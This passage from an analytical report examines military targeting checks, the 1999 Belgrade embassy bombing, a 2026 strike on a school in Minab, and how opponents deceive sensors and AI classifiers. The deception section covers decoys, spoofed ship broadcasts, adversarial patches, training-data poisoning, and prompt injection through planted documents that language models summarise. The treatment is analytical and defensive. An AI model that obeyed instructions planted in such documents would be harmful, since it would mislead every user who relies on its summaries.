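The next step, vetting, checks the intelligence behind a proposed target before anyone approves it for attack. The command sends the folder to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each votes on whether the site performs the function recorded in the database. An agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because it has no relevant expertise or intelligence. Vetting is the check best suited to catching a wrong identity, because the agencies collect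 different kinds of evidence. But each votes only on what its own intelligence supports, so a list of four agencies may include only one that has evidence.

The Joint Staff also lets commanders forgo vetting at greater risk, though it writes that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated." Agencies normally have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours if the command justifies an expedited request. A batch should contain about 20 targets because the agencies have limited capacity, though a command can ask for more.

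During validation, the next step, operations officers check that the target serves the commander's objectives, and a lawyer advises whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They accept the folder's description of the place as a military base and consider whether the force may attack it. A lawyer who would stop an attack on a school has no legal reason to do so if the folder wrongly describes the school as a barracks.

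A separate no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals and schools, but it protects only sites that someone has entered at the right location. A candidate target that fails validation isn't added to the list automatically, so the next planner may get no warning about it.

Last, each command must set a currency limit, the maximum age of the intelligence behind its listed targets. When the intelligence on a target exceeds the limit, the command should remove the target from the list until analysts have vetted and validated it again. Otherwise, the standards call for new vetting only after someone observes a significant change in what the site does.

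| Check | How it could catch a wrong identity | Can a command skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Folder review | A reviewer notices missing or weak sources | No |
| Vetting | An agency holds contrary evidence of its own | Yes, against advice |
| Validation | A lawyer or officer happens to question the description | No, but a commander can delegate it |
| No-strike list | The site is on the list at its current location | No, but the list may be incomplete |
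| Currency limit | The evidence has passed the age limit | No, but each command chooses the limit |
| New vetting | Someone has noticed that the site changed | Yes, if nobody has noticed a change |

Most of these checks compare one record with another. Only the currency limit regularly forces someone to find newer evidence about the site, and it works only if the command keeps it short and enforces it.

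### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 people. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, which the planners believed was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency.

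CIA Director George Tenet explained the error to a House committee that July. The target was the only one the CIA nominated in the campaign. The agency had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates. In mid-April an officer tried to work out the position from two commercial maps, dated 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate or the embassy's current location. The officer therefore estimated the position from addresses on other streets, using a land navigation method that soldiers learn for finding distant points. The method gives only a rough location, and the officer's estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 meters from the real headquarters.

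Reviewers at the military's European headquarters and on the Joint Staff checked the target against their databases and found no conflict. The embassy had moved across the city in 1996, but nobody had entered the new address in the targeting databases, which still listed the old one. Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state who presented the American account in Beijing, acknowledged that American officials had visited the new building several times. Satellite images didn't reveal the mistake because the embassy looked like an office building from above.

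One intelligence officer suspected that the directorate was in a different building nearby. In the days before the attack, he raised this with colleagues and telephoned the military task force in Europe, but the mission went ahead. He did not know that the targeted building was an embassy, so his doubt probably sounded less urgent than it was. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer, disciplined six other employees and commended one who had questioned the target.

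China's government rejected the explanation. *The Observer* reported in October 1999 that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. American and British officials denied this. If the report was right, the Belgrade bombing was not a case of mistaken identity.

According to the official account, the error went undetected for about three weeks, far longer than any air defense crew had. The reviews added little protection because the reviewers consulted databases with the same omission. The no-strike check also tested only whether a protected site lay at the chosen coordinates, and no database showed one. Someone who had asked what evidence placed the arms agency there would have discovered a chain of guesses from three maps.

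The Belgrade case is also a reason not to blame such mistakes on AI alone. Officers made every part of this one with paper maps and ordinary databases, in a campaign that used no learned classifiers to speed up targeting.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

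President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. According to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, analysts who studied images of the attack found that an American-made Tomahawk had hit the neighboring buildings, and that the explosions ran along a line of about 325 meters that included the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Unnamed American officials have since told several news organizations that the United States was responsible.

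The school was once part of the military site, and satellite images from 2013 show it inside the compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. The target record apparently still described the older arrangement, so the label may have been correct when an analyst first entered it. Minab differs in this from Belgrade and the Patriot cases, where the label was wrong from the start.

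Some part of the American government had noticed the change. According to a CNN source cited by The New Arab, a separate surveillance tool had picked it up, but the finding never reached the target database. The Decoder, summarizing a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes a note, reportedly from 2019, that identified the site as a school but was stored in a tool that wasn't linked to the database planners used. That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), where analysts record vetting votes and target lists under the 2016 standards. The DIA runs it and has been late in replacing it with a system called MARS.

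In a more serious account, three sources told CNN that the target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency." They said this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the check for outdated intelligence worked as designed until a person had to act on it. The sources are anonymous, though, and the Pentagon hasn't confirmed their account.

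It is less clear why the record was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had historically been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. That may be why nobody had corrected the entry. Reviewers also had too much to read. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was among them.

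The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by November 26, when O'Connor wrote about the case.

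AI's role is therefore unknown. The investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, according to The New York Times, but they have published no answer. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), says Maven contributed to almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The Minab target therefore probably passed through Maven in some form. But the platform could have proposed the compound, moved it up a ranking, or merely displayed an old entry that a person had already chosen. Each would mean something different for the comparison with air defense.

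The records needed to settle this may not exist. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson told reporters asking about a different strike that there was "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI. The Patriot inquiries could at least establish which symbol the crew had seen.

### Strike tempo

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If a cell of 20 people, the size an Army corps used in its exercises with Maven, had reviewed them all in that time, it would have had about 29 person-minutes per target working without a break, or about 14 working in 12-hour shifts. The 2,000 people who did similar work in 2003 would have had 48 person-hours per target working without a break.

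The calculation is only illustrative, because the size of the cell that handled Iran isn't public and many people outside it also work on targets. The pace also changed during the campaign. The table combines running totals from Central Command, The Philadelphia Inquirer, Democracy Now! and Stanley, and uses the same hypothetical cell for each period.

| Period of the war | Targets struck | Average per day | Person-minutes per target |
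|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 29 |
| To day 12 | 4,500 | 410 | 70 |
| Day 12 to day 32 | 5,500 | 275 | 105 |
| Day 32 to day 38 | 2,000 | 330 | 86 |

Over the full 38 days and 13,000 targets, the average is about 84 person-minutes per target. That is enough time to read a folder and look at an image, but not to resolve a disagreement between agencies. At 20 targets a batch, vetting the first day's targets would take 50 batches, and vetting all 13,000 would take 650.

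Supporters of deliberate targeting can reasonably reply that most of the work on the first day's targets must have happened before the war, since nobody develops 1,000 sites overnight. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command has compiled its target lists over decades. On this view, the 29 minutes would be a final check of a file that others had already examined several times.

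But Minab was among the first day's targets, which should have had the most preparation. Its file had existed for years, but apparently no one reviewed it again shortly before the attack, and a plan to hit 1,000 sites at once leaves the least time for such reviews. Review time the year before would not have been a substitute, because the file needed to be compared with a recent image.

The problem may change later in a war. Admiral Cooper told his superiors in July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. Planners who add new sites will have fresher evidence about them, but fewer people will have reviewed it. Their situation then starts to resemble that of the air defense crews, who also had very recent data and little time.

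### The record in Somalia

Most wrong strikes get less attention than Minab did, so it would help to know whether civilian harm rose or fell when Maven came into use in a country. Airwars, which documents civilian casualties, tried to find out for Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the program had reduced harm there.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives figures that Airwars published with The Intercept, comparing the two years before and after December 2017, when Project Maven's computer vision reached an air base in Somalia. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

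At the earlier rate of about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The higher number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

Neither part of the increase can be attributed to Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically." The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software.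 The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars couldn't compare strikes with and without it.

The rules loosened about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes strikes under the new rules. Monthly counts would be more informative than before-and-after totals. If the jump came in the spring of 2017, the rules are the better explanation, but if it came the following winter, Maven becomes more plausible.

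A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the same data are weak evidence for that claim too. If the program had made strikes in Somalia much more discriminating, one might expect casualties per strike to fall, but they rose. The looser rules could have hidden a real improvement. Bot Mutiny reports, citing Manson's book, that the first Maven models sometimes detected fewer than 10 percent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, though current models may do far better.

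### The dispute over blame

#### People and neglected databases

Albergotti argued within three weeks of the strike that people, rather than AI, had caused the Minab deaths. His sources, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, said that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was a fixed target that analysts had listed long before. Analysts had missed the new walls and the separate entrance, and had failed to record public information about the school.

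The dates support him. If the entry goes back to the years before the fence, it is older than Project Maven, which began in 2017, so no Maven classifier could have created it. Newer software could still have carried the old entry into a plan or ranked it above others.

Albergotti wrote that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, but CNN's sources later said that the platform had repeatedly given them reason to doubt it. Their account makes the human failure worse and shifts the blame from the analysts who kept the database to the people who decided to go ahead.

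Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places the fault higher still, with the Pentagon for giving up its own remedies. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for better mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Their claim is plausible for Minab, because a map of civilian sites should include a school, but nobody had tested the program in a campaign of this size.

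#### AI as an amplifier

Crootof thinks old data probably led to the strike, but she also faults AI for spreading the effects of bad data faster and further while adding unearned confidence. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what the systems produce. He added that a design flaw can do disproportionate damage because software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

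The amplifier argument doesn't require AI to have mislabeled anything. CSIS said Maven allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day as had been possible before, and at a constant error rate, ten times as many strikes produce ten times as many errors. The argument is strong as a general account of why errors add up, but applying it to the Minab school is a guess. If planners had been limited to about 100 strikes that day, they might have left the compound for later, and someone might have checked it in the meantime, or it might have been among the first 100 anyway.

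Larry Lewis, who founded an AI center at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He worried less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the results afterward. The Pentagon has been moving away from such checks. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

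#### Linked data and automatic cross-checks

Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson and want more software. According to The Decoder, they hope that connected systems would have passed the note about the school to the planners, and that a program could compare every target with public services such as Google Maps. The school was easy to find because it had a website, had been online for years, and appeared in Iranian business listings.

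The case is convincing for this target, because a program that looked up the coordinates would probably have found a school. It could have run the same check at any hour and on every target on the list. Albergotti reports that people currently review targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any that look odd to software that compares old and new images. The software therefore checks only targets that a person already doubts. It could instead check the whole list first, and people could then review the targets that had changed.

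The number of targets such a program would flag matters a great deal. Suppose it checked 10,000 sites and flagged 3 percent. Reviewing those 300 sites at half an hour each would take 150 hours, about one working day for a cell of 20 people. If it flagged 30 percent, the same cell would need more than nine working days, and commanders in a hurry would be tempted to ignore the results.

That may be what happened to the warnings CNN's sources described. A warning about old intelligence could appear beside a large share of the targets on a list compiled over decades, and it doesn't help a planner identify which of them have changed. A specific warning, such as "A school has a website at this address", is much harder to dismiss. But even a specific warning can't protect anyone if officials can bypass it without giving a reason.

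Public data can also be incomplete or false. An online map might have saved this school, but many clinics and shelters have no website, and an enemy could register a false school beside a missile store. A cross-check is most useful for finding reasons to hold fire, because an empty result, like a missing IFF reply, is little evidence that a target is hostile.

### When time works as a check

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the radar kept observing it. But a building's label in a database stays the same until someone looks at the site again and changes the record, and ten years can pass without anyone doing either.

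The longer a label goes unchecked, the more likely it is to be wrong. If a list had 10,000 correctly labeled military sites and 1 percent of them changed to civilian use each year, then after ten years without new observations, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, of the labels would be wrong, about 960 sites. If analysts looked at each site every two years and corrected what they found, no more than about 200 would be wrong at any time. The true rate is unknown and surely differs between a missile base and a compound in the middle of a town.

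Adding reviewers, like adding users to a shared map, helps only if they have separate information, which the reviewers of the Belgrade target lacked.

Long observation does little to catch a wrong label when the observers have already made up their minds. In August 2021, American operators followed a car through Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They had far more time than the crew of the Vincennes but made a similar error, which Crootof attributes to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in line with what one already believes.

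So the objection holds for some targets. Deliberate targeting offers a protection that no Patriot crew had if a planner orders a new image, someone who hasn't seen the old label describes what is in it, and that description can stop the strike. The military has ample opportunity to do this when the target is a fixed site. In Minab, a recent image would have shown a fence and a separate entrance, and the note identifying the school had reportedly existed for about seven years.

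## Deliberate deception of sensors and classifiers

No inquiry into the main air defense cases found that an enemy had disguised a friendly or civilian aircraft as a threat. Investigators blamed an overly broad missile profile, failed transponders, awkward displays and poor judgment. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports the pilots' claim that their raid caused the confusion in which Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, but a real raid does not count as planting false evidence.

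The cases are therefore a poor guide to errors an opponent causes deliberately. A transponder fails at arbitrary moments, and most of its failures do no harm, whereas an opponent can look for the failure that helps it most and repeat it until someone notices.

Air defense crews face deception, but it seldom leads to an inquiry. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that American forces have used the ADM-160, a small missile that imitates an aircraft on radar, over Iran, where wreckage turned up in September. An Iranian crew that fires at one wastes a missile and gives away its position. Nobody on the crew's own side dies, so a public report is unlikely.

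### Average and worst-case error

Developers usually test a classifier on inputs like those it will meet in ordinary use. The share it gets wrong estimates its average error:

average error = E[ 1(f(x) ≠ y) ]

Here x is an input such as an image, f(x) is the classifier's label and y is the true label. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E is the average over all inputs.

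An opponent doesn't have to supply ordinary inputs. A missile crew can repaint its truck, park it under a net or put something beside it, and then use whichever version the classifier gets wrong. If A(x) is the set of all versions within the crew's reach, including the untouched truck, the relevant quantity is

worst-case error = E[ max 1(f(x′) ≠ y) ], with the maximum over every x′ in A(x)

A classifier's worst-case error rate can't be lower than its average error rate, but it can reach 100 percent even when the average is low. Suppose a crew can present its truck in 1,000 ways and the classifier recognizes it in 990 of them, so that it is 99 percent accurate on average across all the ways. A crew that chooses at random escapes recognition 1 percent of the time, but a crew that knows one of the other ten ways can use it to escape every time.

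The crew first has to find one of those ways. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and 300 give 95 percent. An army at war gets few attempts, because each one risks a truck and the crew may never learn why it survived. The army could practice at far less risk on a copy of the classifier, or on a commercial one that shares some of its weaknesses. This deliberate search for weaknesses distinguishes deception from errors caused by bad weather.

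### Routes and aims

An opponent can introduce false evidence at several places between the object and the label.

| Route | What the opponent falsifies | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and camouflage | The object or its surroundings | A closer look, or a different kind of sensor |
| False broadcasts | The position or identity that a vehicle reports | Radar, images or a registry |
| Altered inputs | Details that affect a network more than a person | A person looking at the image |
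| Poisoned training data | The examples a classifier learns from | Tests on images collected separately |
| Planted text | Documents that a language model reads | Tracing the text to its origin |

The harm from deception depends on the opponent's aim. A launcher that stays hidden can still fire. A decoy makes the attacker waste a weapon, and the strike may kill people living nearby. An opponent could also try to make a friendly or civilian object look hostile, to split an alliance or provoke an attack that would disgrace the attacker. This would produce the errors most like the loss of the Tornado or the Iranian airliner, but there is less evidence about it than about the other aims. Researchers have mostly tested how to hide objects, make false ones appear or disrupt detection in general.

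### Decoys in Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air war against Yugoslavia is one of the few campaigns with a published count of decoys. Aircrews flew about 3,000 strike sorties over Kosovo and reported just under 2,000 hits on tanks, guns and other mobile targets. A team of 200 people looked for a second source for each claim, such as cockpit video, later images or a statement from an observer. *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), by an analyst who had consulted for the Air Force on the campaign, reports that the team validated 1,102 strikes, 25 of them on decoys.

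Decoys accounted for just 2.3 percent of the validated strikes, but the team could count only the decoys it recognized. Cockpit video can show that a bomb hit something shaped like a gun, but not whether the gun was real. The team also set aside nearly half of the crews' claims, roughly 900 strikes, because they lacked a second source, and some of those strikes may have hit decoys too.

Inspectors could have settled more of this on the ground, but they started in early July, after Serbian forces had left with about a hundred tank transporters. The published counts differ widely.

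| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

The counts differ partly because they measure different things. NATO counted strikes with evidence of a hit, whether or not the army later towed the vehicle away. *Newsweek* used a draft from the team that had searched the ground.

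Fisk (1999), in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks in the first stage of the withdrawal, and thought this cast serious doubt on the alliance's claims. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, estimated that there had been 350 tanks in Kosovo. If NATO hit 93 of them, 257 would have been left, so the count conflicts with 93 hits only if many more undamaged tanks followed.

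Serbian troops also used disguise. A NATO pilot, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalled that they drove from village to village in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking. This tactic endangers civilians, because an analyst who knows about it has a reason to distrust every car.

Aircrews and analysts made the Kosovo identifications without learned classifiers. Decoys could do more damage to a program that searches a whole city. In the earlier example of a city with 100 launchers among 100,000 vehicles, the classifier raised 95 true alarms and 100 false ones. If the opponent hides no launchers but adds 200 decoys, and half of them fool the classifier, the share of correct alarms falls from 49 to 32 percent.

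Iran claims to have had similar success in the current war. Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) says that American strikes in July hit decoys, abandoned boats and empty crates. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and relied on its own reading of strike footage, so the claim deserves little weight without outside support.

### False broadcasts near Hormuz

Large ships report their name, position and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast a false report. On November 22, 2026, an Iranian supertanker, the Khat Shekan, appeared on ship-tracking sites, and by the next day it seemed to have sailed past the American blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. The ship probably doesn't exist, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). It had no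 permanent registration number and no earlier voyages, and several other tracking services did not list it.

Satellite images also showed no ship making the reported movements, according to press accounts cited by FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). Before the war, tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil had used a less clumsy deception, taking the identities of demolished ships. A borrowed identity comes with a registration number and a history, so a quick search may not expose it.

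There was no ship where the Khat Shekan appeared to be. A fake that attached a hostile identity to a real merchant ship would be more dangerous. President Trump was threatening at the time to sink any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade.

False broadcasts also undermine how a fusion program weighs evidence. Suppose that in peacetime a ship's broadcast is 1,000 times as likely when the ship is there as when it isn't. The program would learn to multiply the odds that the ship is there by 1,000 when it receives the broadcast. But an opponent who can send the broadcast at will can make it about as likely in both cases, and then the broadcast should leave the odds unchanged. The program can't learn this from peacetime records.

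Ships can also mislead by switching off their transponders. In September, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) reported that independent tracking data showed single-digit numbers of ships passing through the strait in each direction. American naval data put the traffic at about 30 transits a day. A map built only from the tracking data would have missed many of them. Radar and satellites can still detect a ship that has switched off its transponder (Sharma, 2026, *Dark Transits in Hormuz*), but someone then has to identify it.

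Even when a ship keeps broadcasting on AIS, the information about who it belongs to may be wrong. The *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that monitors shipping in the region, relied only on AIS for its transit figures in August. It marked five flags of registry as false in lists covering about 40 transits.

Jamming is cruder than spoofing because it drowns out satellite navigation signals without replacing them. A captain will notice a lost signal more easily than a false position, which can look normal. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that jamming affects up to 1,000 ships a day near the strait and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation.

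Like an AIS report, an airliner's civilian transponder code helps with identification only if nobody has a reason to fake it.

### Altered images

Researchers can calculate patterns that make a network miss or mislabel an object, sometimes with changes a person would barely notice. The usual measure is the fooling rate, which *SAIPAS* (2025) defines as the share of correctly labeled inputs that the network gets wrong after the attack. A fooling rate of 70 percent would cut a network's accuracy from 95 percent to roughly 30 percent.

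Success rates of about that size are common when the attacker has full access to the network and can change the digital image itself. Under those conditions, *SRAW-Attack* (2026) compared attacks on eight networks that sort radar images into ten types of vehicle. Three standard methods succeeded 70 to 73 percent of the time on average. An army trying to fool an enemy's radar would have to change the echoes from a real vehicle, without access to the network that processes them.

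Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how patterns designed on a computer perform in the physical world. The patterns were meant to hide cars from a detector trained on overhead images, and were again designed with full knowledge of the network. In simulation, they reduced the detector's average precision, a standard score for finding objects, from 56 percent to between 4 and 11 percent. Random patterns also reduced it, to between 20 and 40 percent, so covering part of the scene accounted for some of the effect.

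They then printed the patterns and filmed three cars from 40 to 60 meters up. The detector's score for a car fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level, depending on the light, the place and the position of the pattern. The printed patterns still worked, but less predictably than in simulation. Patterns laid around the car had reduced the score most in simulation, but on the street they reduced it less than patterns on the roof did. The cars were much closer to the camera than they would be to a satellite, and the detector was old.

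*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites a team that tested printed patterns on overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work suggested. Overhead images also contain many objects, so one pattern can rarely affect them all.

Shaya's radar classifier lost accuracy on vehicles viewed from new angles, and a disguise designed for one angle may likewise fail at another. *SAIPAS* presents radar disguises designed to work from many angles, but only in simulation. For now, a net or a barn may hide a truck more dependably than a calculated pattern, and the crew can use either without knowing anything about the enemy's software.

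### Poisoned data and planted text

An opponent can also interfere with a classifier before anyone uses it. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, lists poisoned training data as one such attack. If someone adds false examples to the training data, the network learns the error as if it were correct. Tests on images from the same dataset may not reveal the error, because those images can contain the same false labels.

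A military's training data are harder to reach than a public image set, but an opponent may be able to corrupt them without breaking into a system. If analysts mistake a decoy for a launcher and add its image to the collection, the classifier will learn to identify such decoys as launchers. The risk grows when units in the field train their own models within hours, because they have little time to confirm what each image shows. This route is plausible, but public accounts of Maven describe no poisoned data.

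Planted text can mislead the language models that process reports. Maven's sources include intercepted signals and captured documents, many of them written by an opponent. A false document could contain wording that a model treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. It could also contain a lie, which an opponent could repeat in several places to exploit double counting.

Commanders have dealt with forged orders and planted documents for centuries, and analysts expect them. But when a language model summarizes such documents, a single forgery could mislead every user who asks about the same subject. The summary may also leave out signs, such as odd phrasing or a missing letterhead, that would have made a human reader suspicious.

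### Different sensors as a defense

People usually reply that a fused picture is harder to fool than a single sensor, and the Khat Shekan case supports this. A false AIS signal is easy to send, but a decoy that looks like a supertanker in satellite images has to be about the size of one.

The protection a second sensor gives depends on how the system combines the two and on what the opponent wants. Suppose an opponent has an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each sensor.

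| Rule for labeling an object a target | Chance of creating a false target | Chance of hiding a real one |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 30% | 30% |
| Both sensors must detect it | 9% | 51% |
| Either sensor is enough | 51% | 9% |

No rule is best against both kinds of deception. A military that wants to protect civilians should require both sensors to agree before an attack, and accept that this makes hiding easier. A commander worried about missing a launcher will want to act on either sensor alone. A system can let one sensor start a search but require both to agree before a strike.

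The table also assumes that the opponent fools each sensor separately. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) drops that assumption for a self-driving car with a camera and LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser. Khan and Hasan inserted a false object into the camera image and matching points at the same place in the laser data. The car's perception program accepted the object in 85.5 percent of attempts across 400 recorded scenes, and agreement between the sensors made it more likely to do so. Khan and Hasan simulated the signals instead of producing them with equipment, so the figure doesn't show how often a real attacker could align the false image with the false laser points.

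*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed shapes that evaded every camera-and-LiDAR detector in one set of tests. It also describes an attack that alters only the arrival time of sensor data. Delaying the LiDAR by a single frame cut one measure of detection accuracy by 88.5 percent, because the camera and LiDAR data no longer came from the same moment.

Fusion can also fail because the system relies mostly on one sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs that combine a car's camera and radar. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded driving data. The strongest camera blur reduced the precision of the two object detectors by about a quarter and increased one distance estimator's error fivefold. Removing 70 percent of the radar points reduced the detectors' precision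 by less than 3 percent.

A detector that performs almost as well without most of its radar data can't be getting much help from the radar when the camera is wrong, so the radar result is less reassuring than it first appears. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match. Radar data can adjust those proposals but can do little to override them. The comparison between blur and missing radar points is limited, because nobody can say how much blur is equivalent to losing 70 percent of the points, and the researchers did not search for the most damaging disturbance of either kind.

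Analysts could also make a fused picture depend on one sensor. If they look for an intercepted call only after the vision model has marked a truck, and ignore calls that match nothing on the map, the picture depends on the camera even though it lists two sources. An engineer can check for this by feeding the system a false image with accurate data from every other source and seeing whether the label changes.

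Fewer defenses than attacks have been tested. *SoK* found that developers had mostly built defenses for one sensor at a time. Training a network on altered images helps against similar alterations, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it can still fail against new ones. They recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking whether the sensors contradict each other, but they haven't measured how well either method works. Strict checking may also discard accurate reports, as it probably did in Kosovo, where NATO's demand for a second source removed nearly half of the reported hits.

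Combining different sensors protects best against deception when the opponent would have to fake a separate physical effect for each one, and when any one of them can block the label. Watching a site over time also helps, because a decoy that looks right in one image may never move, refuel or receive visitors. But the opponent has time to prepare a decoy at a fixed site, and a convincing one can stay in a database as long as an outdated label can.

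Air defense also uses encrypted IFF replies, which an enemy can't easily forge without the codes. Friendly vehicles on a shared map can carry something similar, but hospitals and schools can't, because a code given to every civilian building would soon reach the other side. The more often an opponent imitates civilians, the less a civilian appearance will protect real civilians, and the more their safety will depend on someone checking the site by other means.

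## Warning signs the air defense cases predict

The Patriot battery that fired on the Tornado was missing its communications suite, and the Gettysburg's identification systems had been failing for weeks before the cruiser shot down a Navy jet. In both cases someone knew about the problem beforehand. If fused targeting pictures fail in the same way, similar problems should appear before a mistaken strike, and staff could count some of them.

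The table lists ten warning signs that follow from the cases. Its last column separates what the press reported before the strike on the school in Minab from what came out afterward and what remains unknown.

| Warning sign | Air defense precedent | Who could see it | Possible false alarm | Known before Minab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known identification fault left in service | Poor Mode 4 results in exercises before 2003 | Program office, testers | The fault no longer affects anyone | Partly public: low accuracy in bad weather |
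| Object with two identities, or a label that flips | The Iranian airliner's two track numbers | Managers of the shared map | The site really has two uses | Unknown |
| No contact with a second source | The Tornado battery's missing communications suite | Targeting cell, network staff | A short outage | Unknown |
| Contrary report outside the picture | The message reportedly stuck in the Gettysburg's computer | Auditor with access to every database | The contrary report is wrong | Present, by later accounts |
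| Old evidence behind a fresh-looking label | Old IFF replies on the Gettysburg's display | Database managers | The site has not changed | Present, by later accounts |
| Faster approvals, almost no rejections | The Patriot operator who accepted advice unexamined | Commanders with review logs | The labels have improved | Speed public, rejections unknown |
| High confidence, falling confirmed accuracy | Spurious missile tracks in 2003 | Developers, testers | Analysts confirmed only hard cases | Public for an Air Force experiment, unknown for Maven |
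| Slow recall of a corrected label | The delayed cease-fire on the Gettysburg | Network managers | The late copies are in archives | Unknown |
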